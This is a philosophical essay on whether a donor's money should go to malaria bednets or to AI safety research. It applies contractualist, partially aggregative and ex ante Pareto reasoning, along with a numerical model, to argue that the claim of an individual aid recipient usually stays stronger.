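# The global poor as recipients of aid and as potential victims of AI catastrophe

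## The choice between aid and AI safety, and how single claims are compared

Writers on the ethics of giving disagree about whether money should go to helping the world's poorest people now or to lowering the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will one day kill everybody. The poor stand to gain from both, since they would die in such a catastrophe like everyone else, but writers on the dispute tend to treat the two causes as having separate beneficiaries. How much this overlap matters depends on how one compares what different people stand to gain, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

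A donor with a fixed sum to give can either buy bednets for part of a poor district, to protect people from the mosquitoes that carry malaria, or fund research that aims to make AI less dangerous. A three-year-old girl lives in the district. Aid here means health and poverty programmes for very poor people, including bednets, vaccines, deworming pills and cash transfers. Safety work means any research, policy or other effort to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, an event in which AI kills everyone or nearly everyone alive.

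The bednets lower the girl's chance of dying of malaria. Her benefit is only a chance because she might well survive without a net, and because donors seldom know whom they are helping. The research organisation Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity) compares an ordinary donation to picking people at random in some region and giving each a net. If the net does save her, she gains all the years of life that malaria would have taken. An AI catastrophe would take those years too, along with anything aid had made possible that she had not yet enjoyed, such as the later years of a healthy childhood. Safety work therefore also slightly lowers her chance of dying in one particular way, although few people would think of her as a beneficiary of an AI research grant.

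### Claims and the transmitter room

Philosophers discuss such choices in terms of claims. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) gives the usual definition, on which a person has a claim when one available option would leave her better off than another, and the claim's strength depends on the size of the difference to her. Some authors, including Curran, call claims "complaints". Claims compete when the agent cannot satisfy them all. The girl's claim to the bednets competes with her claim to the safety work because the donor can pay for only one of them.

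The best-known theory to rest on claims of this kind is contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that, roughly, Scanlon considers an act wrong if it would break any set of principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. A person may object to a principle only on her own behalf, because of what it would do to her or how it would treat her, and not on behalf of a group. She must also consider what the alternatives would do to others. If every alternative would burden someone else more than the principle burdens her, she cannot reasonably reject it.

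Scanlon's test case is the Transmitter Room, which *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes from his book. Electrical equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers must turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching and that won't end for another hour. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon says they should rescue Jones now, however large the audience.

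Jones has a claim to escape an hour of agony. Each viewer, even the ten-millionth, has a far weaker claim to a quarter of an hour of football. No viewer's claim comes near Jones's, so nobody can reasonably reject a principle that requires the rescue. This method of comparing individuals' claims one against one, without adding them up, is called pairwise comparison. A non-aggregative view relies on it throughout, and in most cases this means that the agent should satisfy the strongest individual claim.

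Bertram remarked in a blog post that the example fails as an appeal to common moral conviction. One commenter noted that Jones faces a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, and that people may side with him for that reason rather than because they object to adding up claims. Death versus Headaches, which *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) uses to introduce the theory, avoids this difficulty because both sides face a harm. An agent can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache, and the contractualist still saves Ann.

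### Why some philosophers refuse to add up

A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of well-being, has to say that enough headaches outweigh Ann's life. Curran collects the reasons for resisting this verdict. One is how wrong it seems. In one of her cases, a bystander can stop a train before it runs over an unconscious man, but doing so will make the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. This judgment is supported by an argument from what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. A thousand people with one headache each do not make up a person with a thousand headaches. Nobody suffers the total, so nobody can complain of it. Frances Kamm adds that weighing headaches at all when someone is about to die is disrespectful, because it fails to take seriously what that person has at stake.

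Refusing to aggregate claims also has awkward consequences. In a case from John Taurek, the tide has cut off five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one of the rocks in time. All six have the same claim. Comparing the claims in pairs gives a tie, which suggests tossing a coin, but most people think the lifeguard should save the five. Scanlon first replied that if the extra swimmers made no difference to the decision, any one of them could complain of being ignored. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a later paper for a colloquium at New York University, he calls it a mistake to have barred aggregation altogether. He now thinks the reason to save the sixth swimmer is balanced by the equal reason to save one of the five, and the reasons to save the other four settle the matter. He also holds that the viewers in the Transmitter Room case lose because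 their enjoyment is not relevant to a decision about a man in great pain, though he admits he has no general account of relevance.

Relevance is also central to partially aggregative views, which add up only claims that are strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed the version that most of this literature discusses, Aggregate Relevant Claims. The agent finds the strongest competing claim and discards every claim that is too weak beside it. She then adds up the rest, giving stronger claims more weight, and picks the option with the larger sum. On this view, enough people facing paraplegia can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing headaches can.

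Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for which weaker claims can be added together to outweigh a stronger one. A weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it would be morally permitted to put his own interest before the stranger's. He would be permitted to save himself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, but not to let the stranger die to avoid a headache. In a survey that Voorhoeve reports, 63.9 per cent of 532 respondents gave answers that fit his view that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. Another 31.2 per cent thought that neither could, and 4.1 per cent thought that both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve concedes that people interested in the topic probably answered more often,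 so the figures show little about the general public. Some philosophers also criticise the view, and Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, replies to one of them, Joe Horton.

These distinctions determine whether the number of people whom safety work protects should affect the donor's choice. A utilitarian adds up every small reduction in each person's risk. On a strictly non-aggregative view, no number of weaker claims can outweigh one stronger claim. On a partially aggregative view, they can do so only if each person's gain from safety work is large enough compared with the girl's gain from a bednet.

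### Judging a risk before or after the event

The outcomes so far have been certain, but bednets and safety work only change people's chances of being harmed, so a theory of claims must include a way to measure the strength of a claim to a chance. Suppose a disease threatens all the children in a country. A vaccine will protect nearly all of them, but a rare reaction will kill a few who would otherwise have lived, and no test can identify them beforehand. One can judge the vaccination programme ex ante, by each child's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Every child's prospects are better with the vaccine, so no child has a claim against it. One can also judge it ex post, by what happens to people in each possible outcome. Then whichever child the vaccine kills has a very strong claim against it.

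Rüger borrows an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill one million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying because the vaccine fails. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The second is therefore better ex ante for every child. But about a thousand children will die if it is used, and a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one who cannot use a leg, so an ex post contractualist picks the first.

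Both approaches have problems. Without a discount for improbability, the ex post approach seems to forbid driving, since in a large city some blameless accident is bound to kill a pedestrian who would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive. The ex ante approach makes its verdicts depend heavily on what the agent knows. Rüger imagines a villain with twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, who will either shoot one of them dead or leave the other twenty-five with lesser injuries. If the agent can see that Zeta is the one who would be shot, contractualism protects her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one-in-twenty-six chance of dying, so the shooting is the better gamble for all of them and the ex ante view allows it. It is hard to believe that making the glass opaque could make the killing permissible. Scanlon favoured ex post judgement in 1998, but according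 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and most other contractualists now prefer ex ante judgement or a mixture of the two.

An ex ante judge can consider the girl in the district, whom anyone could name today. Her claim to the bednets is as strong as the improvement they make to her prospects. An ex post judge considers whoever would die without a bednet, even though nobody can name that person yet.

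### Ten patients and one hundred million citizens

Curran has built a case that tests these views on a choice between medicine and AI safety. In Catastrophic Risk, a philanthropist named Arthur has money for one of two projects. He can fund a treatment for ten patients who have exhausted every other option. Without it all ten will certainly die, and with it all ten will almost certainly live. Alternatively, he can fund AI security research. A country of one hundred million people currently faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI-related catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes, and his donation would lower that risk to five in ten million. (The catastrophe in this example stops at the country's borders.)

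The donation therefore removes a risk of one in two million. Across one hundred million people, that saves fifty lives in expectation, forty more than the treatment saves. Anyone who simply adds up expected lives will choose the research. But the treatment raises a patient's chance of survival from zero to nearly one, while the research raises a citizen's by one in two million, so a single patient's claim is about two million times as strong as a single citizen's. The figure of fifty is also only an average, because the catastrophe either happens and kills one hundred million people or does not happen and kills nobody. Curran concludes that non-aggregative and partially aggregative views both favour the patients, whether one judges ex ante or ex post, and Rethink Priorities reaches a similar conclusion about bednets and extinction risk.

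Arthur's two projects help different people. Curran describes the hundred million as "other people", and the patients never stand to gain from the research. This is reasonable given her target, longtermism, which urges donors to attend to people in the very far future. The hundred million stand in for people who will live a thousand or more years from now, none of whom could be patients today. But an AI catastrophe within the lifetime of people now alive would kill the patients too, if they had survived until then. Rethink Priorities comes close to making this point. It observes that every living person would gain from a lower risk of extinction, and that the people who receive bednets face the same harm, death. It then returns, however, to comparing a few people who gain a lot with many who gain very little.

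Suppose instead that the ten patients are citizens of the threatened country. The other 99,999,990 citizens have a claim only to the research, while each patient has a claim to both the research and the treatment. A patient can compare her two claims without worrying about the separateness of persons, because her own life is at stake in both. What does this change for someone who decides by comparing single claims?

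## The argument that safety work serves aid recipients too

Safety research would hardly benefit those ten patients, because their illness would probably kill them before any AI catastrophe could. The three-year-old girl in the malarial district is a better test of the argument. She will probably survive even without a bednet, and then be exposed for decades to whatever danger AI turns out to pose. If the donor funds safety work instead of nets, she loses some protection against malaria and gains a little against AI.

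A defender of safety work can turn this overlap into an argument:

1. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone whom aid could reach.
2. What aid gives a person lasts only as long as she lives.
3. Safety work lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, and with it each recipient's own chance of dying in one.
4. To sacrifice a person for others is to take something from her for the sake of benefits that go only to them.
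5. So a donor who chooses safety work over aid does not sacrifice the recipients for others.

The first three premises appear in different publications, mostly for other purposes. The fourth premise and the conclusion are a reconstruction of where the first three might lead.

The first premise appears in its bluntest form in *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It. On this account AI brings great wealth and power until it crosses some unknown threshold, and then it kills everyone. A weaker version would also do. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, count any event that kills at least five billion people as a global catastrophe, and they assume that everyone is equally likely to be among the dead. With fewer than nine billion people alive, the girl's chance of dying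 in such an event would be at least five in nine. (She might be safer or less safe than the average person, which is a separate question.)

The second premise, survival dependence, is an instance of a more general point. In *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), the blogger technicalities argued that extinction would destroy whatever people value, whether art, democracy or health, and prevent any more of it, so everyone has a reason to want extinction prevented. Applied to aid, this means that if a bed net saves a girl at three and AI kills her at twelve, she gets nine more years of life when she might have had sixty. The catastrophe would not undo the years she had already enjoyed. Safety work also depends on aid to benefit these children, since it does nothing for a child who dies of malaria at four.

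In economic terms, the third premise is that reducing the risk of human extinction is a public good. Once anybody provides it, everybody benefits, so nobody can lower the risk for the rich alone. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the speaker uses this idea to explain why markets and governments are likely to spend too little on reducing extinction risk, with advanced AI as a case study.

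Still, the third premise can fail. In Sanjay's forum thread *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?* (2023), one contributor suspected that technical safety work had so far made things worse, because it made chatbots pleasant enough to attract investment and so sped up AI development. Another thought that people who consider the problem almost impossible to solve should work on near-term causes, but had never seen anyone do so. If nothing can lower the risk, the first two premises support delivering aid quickly, while the recipients are alive to enjoy it. The third premise also assumes that death is bad for the person who dies. A reader of technicalities pointed out that a follower of Epicurus denies this and should probably put improving people's lives first.

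### Arguments from the interests of people now alive

Much of this discussion has taken place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Its members disagree about whether the case for safety work depends on future generations. *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk*, a post by an AI safety researcher, argues that it does not. The post expresses some sympathy for person-affecting views, which roughly count only effects on people who will exist anyway, and holds that extinction risk matters on most reasonable moral views. A writer called technicalities considered whether people with person-affecting views might have no duty to work on extinction risk, then decided that a high enough chance of extinction within one lifetime, perhaps 1 per cent, would probably give them that duty too.

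Some participants in online debates go further and call AI safety a global health issue. They argue that if AI is likely to kill a poor person within ten years, preventing her death belongs in the same category as treating her for a disease. Others reply that "global health" normally refers to programmes backed by good evidence, whereas attempts to prevent a catastrophe are speculative and offer no chance to learn from repeated trials. Even if AI safety is classified as global health, it can still compete with other health programmes for the same money.

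Shulman and Thornley make the most detailed case based on the interests of people alive today. Using published estimates, they put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17 per cent or more over the next century. This gives an American alive today about a 1 per cent risk of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion and cut the decade's risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point. That cut is worth at least $646 billion by the methods American agencies use to value safety regulations, and about $517 billion of this reflects benefits to Americans already alive. They add that the measures would also protect people in other countries.

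That last remark includes the girl in their argument, but only as an additional consideration. The calculation adds up small reductions in risk across 330 million people, which a non-aggregative view does not allow. It also addresses only whether the measures are worth their cost to Americans, while the donor needs to know whether they do more than bednets would for the same money.

Other writers doubt that the interests of people alive today are enough to put safety work ahead of aid. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* argues for this view, and a commenter on the post agrees, arguing that each further donation to reduce extinction risk will do less good as more money arrives. technicalities also concedes that showing that preventing extinction is good does not show that it is the most important thing to do.

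Taking the danger seriously doesn't close this gap either. The contributor to Sanjay's thread who worried about speeding up AI put the chance of extinction from AI within thirty years at 1 to 5 per cent. They calculated that lowering that risk by one part in a million would avert 8,000 deaths in expectation, but still expected to do more good over a career by other means. In any case, they wanted to work on problems that hit the poor hardest rather than ones that threaten everyone equally.

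### Who gains from which option

These writers mostly compare total benefits. A donor who compares individual people's claims has to ask who would be better off under each option, and two kinds of dominance can help answer this. An option has person-by-person dominance over another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It has outcome-by-outcome dominance if its results are at least as good however things turn out, and better in at least one case. Safety work does not have outcome-by-outcome dominance over aid, because if no catastrophe was coming, bed nets would have saved children and safety research would have saved nobody.

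For the comparison person by person, everyone now alive belongs to one of three groups.

The people aid would reach are all those whose prospects it would improve, including the girl, the other children who would get nets, and any neighbours who would catch malaria less often because fewer people around them were infected. They stand to gain from either aid or safety work.

Safety work slightly improves the prospects of poor people whom the donor's aid would not reach. For example, a donor may have enough money to buy bed nets for only one district. A boy in the next district is just as poor and just as exposed to malaria, but he gets no net whether the donor funds aid or safety work, so only safety work helps him.

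Everyone else, including the donor and better-off people in every country, also gains slightly from safety work but nothing from the nets.

If the third premise holds, safety work is better than aid for the boy and for everyone else the aid would not reach. Only the people aid would reach could be worse off with safety work instead, so any dispute is about them. Safety work therefore partially dominates aid, meaning that it is better for everyone except a limited group, whose members also get some benefit from it.

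The last clause is important because an option that benefits everyone but one person may simply be a way of abandoning that person. In Scanlon's Transmitter Room, keeping the football on the air is better for everyone except Jones, who gets nothing from it. Unlike Jones, the girl does get something from safety work.

The boy's case also complicates the idea of putting the poor first. A donation for nets helps some poor people a lot, while safety work helps all of them a little, along with the rich. The boy and the girl are equally poor, so anyone who gives extra weight to the claims of the worse off has to give it to both. If the girl's claim is stronger, it is because a net would help her more than safety work would help him.

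### Being repaid in part

Rethink Priorities asks a donor to imagine explaining themselves to a desperately poor person whose child may die because the donor moved money from bednets to extinction risk. Since an AI catastrophe would threaten the child too, the donor can say that the research makes her a little safer, instead of appealing only to other people's needs.

This weakens the objection from the separateness of persons, because the same person bears the loss and enjoys the gain. Parents take a child to the dentist because the child who endures the drilling also gets the healthy tooth. In the same way, any benefit the girl gets from safety work helps make up for what she loses by going without a net.

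But the protection that aid recipients get from safety work may not fully make up for the aid they lose. Suppose a mother can afford either medicine for her daughter or a smoke alarm for the stairwell of their block of flats, which would protect the daughter and all their neighbours. If the alarm did more for the daughter than the medicine would, the mother could justify buying it by the daughter's interests alone. If it did less, the daughter would be worse off on balance, and only the neighbours' safety could justify buying it.

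The girl's loss divides in the same way. Safety work compensates her for one part of it within her own life, and the objection from the separateness of persons no longer applies to that part. The objection applies in full to the rest, if there is any. The fourth premise of the overlap argument is therefore too strong. It counts a loss as a sacrifice only if the benefits go entirely to others, so a donor could avoid the charge of sacrificing someone by giving the victim one per cent of the benefits. A citizen in Curran's AI case who gave up a useful medical treatment for the research's tiny reduction in risk would be compensated in part, but would still have every reason to complain.

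A more modest conclusion is defensible. Recipients lose less when a donor chooses safety work than it first appears, by exactly the amount that safety work benefits them. The usual definition of a claim already allows for this, because it compares the available options. When the only alternative to aid is safety work, the girl's claim to aid is what aid would add to her prospects minus what safety work would add. This subtraction is easy to overlook when each option is measured against doing nothing and only the largest gains are then compared. It could even reverse her claim, since Rethink Priorities concedes that safety work wins on contractualist grounds if the risk is high enough and the donor can reduce it by enough.

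### The ex ante Pareto principle

If so, and if the same were true of every other recipient, partial dominance would become complete. The donor would then need only one more premise to reach a verdict, the ex ante Pareto principle. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* defines one policy as ex ante Pareto superior to another if each person's prospects under it are at least as good and at least one person's are better. The principle forbids choosing a policy when a superior one is available. Economists and philosophers have long applied the idea to medicine. For instance, Gibbard's *The Prospective Pareto Principle and Equity of Access to Health Care* uses a version of it to examine whether justice requires that everyone have access to every kind of treatment.

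People who refuse to add up claims can accept partial dominance, because it never weighs one person's gain against another's loss. Curran calls it "extremely plausible" and considers it a point against ex post non-aggregative views that they violate it. But ruling out such trade-offs also makes the principle very demanding. If the girl's prospects are even slightly worse under safety work, it doesn't rank the two options, however many billions of people would gain. Partial dominance alone therefore doesn't settle the choice between aid and safety work.

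It is also unclear whose probabilities to use. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish the ex ante Pareto principle, which respects unanimous preferences before anyone knows the outcome, from an ex post version that respects them afterwards. They find that one can accept social criteria based on both principles together under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where people must supply their own. Estimates of AI risk differ enormously, so this choice looks much more like one made under uncertainty.

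Some philosophers reject the principle even where the probabilities are agreed. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) describes Teresa, who can give one of two medicines to Adam and Bill, two children who are going blind. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight, which is worth 0.8 to each. The second leaves one with excellent sight, worth 1, and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to get the better result. Each boy's prospects are better with the second medicine, since the average of 1 and 0.65 is 0.825. But if Teresa knew which boy would end up with the severe impairment, her concern for the worse off would lead her to choose the first medicine. She would choose it whichever boy it was, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it even without knowing.

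They acknowledge that their argument has limits. It does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake or when everyone's outcomes rise and fall together. More generally, it applies only if full information would always lead to the same choice. The choice between aid and safety work does not meet this condition, because a donor with full information would fund the research if it was going to prevent a catastrophe and buy nets if no catastrophe was coming. So the objection does not defeat the principle in this case.

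Ossenkopp (2026) raises a different worry in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*. Suppose everyone in a country will lose a finger to a disease unless they are vaccinated, but the vaccine carries a tiny risk of death. If the risk is small enough, vaccination is in everybody's interest. Now suppose the vaccine kills exactly those who carry a certain gene, and nobody knows which ten inhabitants carry it. In a population of ten million, each person still faces only a one-in-a-million risk, but many people find vaccination much harder to accept. Ossenkopp argues that the second case contains a conflict of interest between the ten and everyone else, which we overlook if we judge by each person's prospects.

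Whether bednets resemble the second case depends on why some children die of malaria. If it is mostly luck, and each child's fate is independent of the others', bednets are closer to the first case. If some children are already more likely to die because they have weak immunity or sleep beside a swamp, their interest in the nets conflicts with everyone else's interest in safety work, even though the donor doesn't know who they are.

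The last difficulty concerns how the donor picks people out, and *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* illustrates it with another medical case. A doctor, Penelope, has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4 and none 0. If she gives the whole dose to whoever arrives first, with no idea who that will be, each patient's prospects are worth 5. Splitting the dose gives them only 4 each, so giving it to the first arrival seems better for both. But Penelope can also think of them as "the first to arrive" and "the second to arrive". Under those descriptions, the first gets 10 and the second gets 0, so the second would do better if she split the dose.

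The paper's preferred solution is to call a policy superior only if it is superior under every suitable way of describing the people affected. This would make complete dominance very hard for safety work to achieve. Suppose safety work improved the prospects of the girl, and of every other child in the district whom the donor could name, more than a net would. The donor could still think of one of them as "the child whom the nets would help most". If the donation is large enough that the nets would almost certainly save at least one life, that child's prospects are far better with the nets than with safety work.

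## Why a recipient's claim to aid usually stays stronger

Safety work would be better than aid for everyone only if it did more for the girl in the malarial district than a bednet would. The philosophers Bob Fischer and Emma Curran have each compared such claims one person at a time, and both conclude that work on extinction risk usually does far less than aid for any single person. Neither reduces an aid recipient's claim by what she would gain from safety work, but a few illustrative figures show how much that matters.

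### Fischer's argument in three steps

Fischer wrote Rethink Priorities' post on contractualism and bednets with an anonymous collaborator. It is about a donor who can give a substantial sum either to a bednet charity such as AMF or to an organisation that would slightly lower the chance of human extinction.

Fischer begins with harms that will certainly happen unless the donor prevents them. A contractualist frees Jones from the shocks in the Transmitter Room even though this cuts off the viewers' football. Failing to prevent small harms is, if anything, easier to justify than causing them, so a contractualist should also prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones. This argument doesn't require a complete ban on adding up claims. Fischer allows that a million people with shocks slightly milder than Jones's might come before Jones.

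The second step applies the same reasoning to risks. Suppose Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people have a 1 per cent chance each, and an agent can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths on average and helping Amy only half a death, but Fischer thinks Amy probably comes first. He measures claims ex ante, by how much help would improve each person's prospects, and Amy's would improve fifty times as much as anyone else's. He again allows that numbers might matter when individual claims are nearly equal, so a thousand people with a 49 per cent risk each might outweigh one person with a 50 per cent risk.

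In the third step, Fischer applies this to the two gifts. Money for nets lowers some people's risk of dying from malaria, while money for preventing extinction lowers the risk of death for everyone alive, but by a comparatively tiny amount. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of one in a million for an extinction-causing asteroid strike and one in thirty for the greatest man-made threat other than AI. He also cites the common assumption that efforts to reduce extinction risk might lower it by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. He admits that a particular child's chance of dying from malaria may also be very low, but says that "the probability of making a difference is quite high".

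That last remark fits poorly with an ex ante view. A large distribution of nets will almost certainly save somebody, but that near-certainty doesn't improve any one child's prospects. If a net lowers each child's risk by one in a thousand, each child has a claim of that size, whether the donor covers a thousand children or a million. So the argument has to rest on how much each gift lowers one person's risk.

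Fischer concedes that AI safety work "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism" if extinction is likely enough and the donor can do enough about it. The danger would also have to come soon enough to threaten people now alive. He adds that estimates of the chance of AI-related extinction in the next few decades differ enormously, and he doubts that most people think the risk is high enough, and their power to lower it great enough, to reverse his verdict in favor of poverty work.

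### Curran's sacrifice test

Curran reaches a similar verdict with the case of Arthur, who must choose between ten dying patients and AI research. A strictly non-aggregative view favours the patients, because each has a far stronger claim than any citizen the research would benefit. A partially aggregative view could favour the research if the citizens' claims were relevant to the patients', because Arthur could then add them up.

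Curran argues that small changes in many people's prospects are irrelevant when someone else is about to die. She thinks that adding up a hundred million of them ignores the separateness of persons and disrespects the person about to die, just as adding up the delays of passengers on a late train would.

Curran supports this with what she calls the sacrifice test, based on Voorhoeve's idea that a weaker claim is relevant only if the person who has it may put it before a stranger's stronger claim. In Risky Rescue, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. No one else can help, and the child will probably die if he does nothing. The road is fairly dangerous and he can't see far along it, so if he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will hit and kill him. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry must cross. By the sacrifice test, a tiny risk of death is therefore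 not relevant to a large one. She acknowledges that some people may judge differently if the tiny risk comes from an abstract "death lottery", but she gives more weight to judgments about everyday situations.

The test gives a less definite answer about bednets. The child across the road will probably die without Harry, whereas a net might lower the girl's risk of death by one in a thousand. Suppose Harry could reduce a stranger's risk by only that much, at a one-in-a-million risk to himself. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) cites roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States, so Harry's risk would be about that of ten drives. Perhaps he still ought to accept it, but refusing would be far less serious than leaving a child to choke. A strictly non-aggregative view still favours the girl, since her claim is much the stronger. On a partially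 aggregative view, it is harder to be sure that billions of very small claims to safety work are irrelevant to hers.

### What each option gives one recipient

A simple model can measure the girl's two claims in years of life. Let r be the amount by which aid cuts her chance of dying now, and L the number of years she would otherwise live. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe, and δ the amount by which safety work lowers p. Suppose any catastrophe would come in exactly T years, although the real risk is spread over many years.

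If aid saves her, she lives another L years without a catastrophe and only T years with one. Her expected gain is (1 − p)L + pT, which simplifies to L − p(L − T). Since aid saves her with probability r, it gives her

r[L − p(L − T)] years.

Safety work helps her only if it prevents a catastrophe that would have taken her last L − T years, so it gives her about

δ(L − T) years.

The true figure is slightly lower, because she might die of malaria before the catastrophe could reach her.

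Suppose a donor has $5 million. Spending it on aid would cover a million people at $5 each and cut each person's chance of dying by one in a thousand, while spending it on safety work would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. Let L be 60 years, T 10 years and p 10 per cent. These numbers are only for illustration.

A child saved by the nets can expect 55 more years of life instead of 60, so survival dependence lowers the value of aid by about 8 per cent. Aid is then worth 0.001 × 55 = 0.055 years to each recipient, or about 20 days. Safety work is worth 0.000001 × 50 = 0.00005 years, or about 26 minutes.

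If the alternative is safety work, the girl's claim to aid is therefore 20 days minus the 26 minutes that safety work would give her, a reduction of less than a tenth of one per cent. The boy in the next district, whom the nets would not reach, has a claim to 26 minutes from safety work, as does anyone else with as many years ahead. If the donor compares claims in pairs, the girl's is much stronger. A donor who counted expected lives saved would choose safety work on the same figures, since the nets would save about 1,000 people and the research about 8,000 out of a world population of eight billion.

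Setting the two benefits equal gives the break-even reduction, the cut in the chance of catastrophe at which safety work does as much for a recipient as aid does:

δ = r[L/(L − T) − p].

In this case, safety work would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 × (1.2 − 0.1) = 0.0011, which is 1,100 times the reduction the donor's money achieves. When the danger is fairly small and fairly close, safety work has to lower the chance of catastrophe by roughly as much as aid lowers the recipient's chance of dying now. Even a reduction of one basis point would be only one-eleventh of what is needed.

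Much longer lives would barely change this. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post suggested that future technology might let people live for thousands of years, which would make preventing extinction more valuable to people now alive. But a child who survives malaria could live that long too, so raising L from 60 to 1,000 would only lower the break-even reduction from 0.0011 to about 0.0009.

### If catastrophe is likely and close

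One might object that the danger in Arthur's case is very small to begin with. Curran replies that claims to long-term work are weak mainly because we can lower the risk only slightly, and that this holds whether the risk is large or small. She says this is because nobody can steer the very far future with much certainty, but that is a weaker reason for pessimism about a danger five or ten years away.

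Her point about the size of the danger is nonetheless mostly right. The benefit of safety work to the girl depends on δ, not directly on p. But a larger p reduces the benefit of aid, because she is less likely to live long enough to enjoy it. If there were a 90 per cent chance of a catastrophe in five years, a child saved by the nets could expect to live only 10.5 more years.

| | p = 0.1, T = 10 | p = 0.9, T = 5 |
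|---|---|---|
| Expected years gained by a child whom aid saves | 55 | 10.5 |
| Value of aid to each recipient | 20 days | 3.8 days |
| Value of safety work to each recipient | 26 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Break-even reduction | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

Survival dependence now removes more than four-fifths of aid's value, but aid still gives each recipient about 190 times as much as safety work does. Even if the catastrophe were certain to come without the donation, a child saved by the nets would gain five years of life, and the break-even reduction in risk would be about 0.00009. So a donor who expects disaster soon has reason to prefer safety work on the girl's behalf only if he also believes that his money would noticeably reduce the danger.

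### How the size of the budget matters

A donor who gives ten times as much to aid can cover ten million people, but each of them still gets the same one-in-a-thousand reduction in risk. Giving ten times as much to safety work instead further protects the people it already covers.

A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post used this difference to challenge Fischer's conclusion. Suppose that malaria gives the most vulnerable recipients a 1 per cent risk of death, which aid can remove. A gift of $100,000 could remove that risk for at least one person. Spent on catastrophic risks, the same sum would pay at most about two people for a year, and could hardly lower anybody's risk of death by a percentage point. The same is true of the next $100,000, and of the one after that. But the comparison may change for a whole year's grants. The foundation Open Philanthropy was then giving about $100 million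 a year to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Even that sum lowers each recipient's risk by no more than one point, whereas many people who worry about AI think that $100 million a year could lower the risk of catastrophe by more. If they are right, the people who would have received malaria nets might be better off if the money went to AI safety work.

The same effect appears in the model. If δ grows in proportion to spending, safety work breaks even at 1,100 times the original budget, or $5.5 billion. In the more dangerous scenario, it breaks even at about $950 million. Above the break-even budget, safety work improves each recipient's prospects more than $5 of aid would, and it improves everyone else's too. Partial dominance would then become full ex ante dominance, and a donor could choose safety work without weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

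This makes the verdict depend on what counts as one decision. Imagine 1,200 donors with $5 million each. Each compares the 20 days that nets would give an aid recipient with the 26 minutes that safety work would give anyone else, and buys nets. Together they give 1.2 billion people about 20 days each. If they had all funded safety work instead, those same people would have gained about 22 days each, and everyone else would have gained something too. Each donor satisfied the strongest claim he faced, but everyone's prospects are worse than if all the donors had funded safety work.

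Another commenter raised a more general version of this worry, asking how a society of contractualists would deal with climate change or the prevention of war, where no one person's contribution does much. Fischer answered that we have to ask what we owe to people given the alternatives, and that the needs of starving children may well come first. The commenter thought it would be bizarre if would-be climate scientists all earned money for bednets instead. Contractualists may have a better answer, because Scanlon's theory tests principles for general conduct. An aid recipient could object to a principle requiring every donor to buy nets if she would do better under one requiring them all to fund safety work. On that reading, the relevant budget is all the donors' combined money.

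The route to full dominance also assumes that a rich donor would keep spending $5 a head, when he might instead look for people whom aid would help much more. The commenter who raised the funding question noted that some places where AMF works have as many as 300 malaria cases a year per 1,000 people. Someone there with a weak immune system and a 50 per cent chance of dying if infected would face a 15 per cent risk of death in a year. The commenter called this estimate naive, partly because such a person may already have a net. But if aid could remove a risk that large, safety work would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by 16.5 percentage points to help her as much. The whole danger in the first scenario is only 10 per cent, so even eliminating it would not be enough. If aid could lower even one recipient's risk by more than about nine points, safety work would not achieve full dominance,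 however large the budget.

### Whether more money buys proportionally more safety

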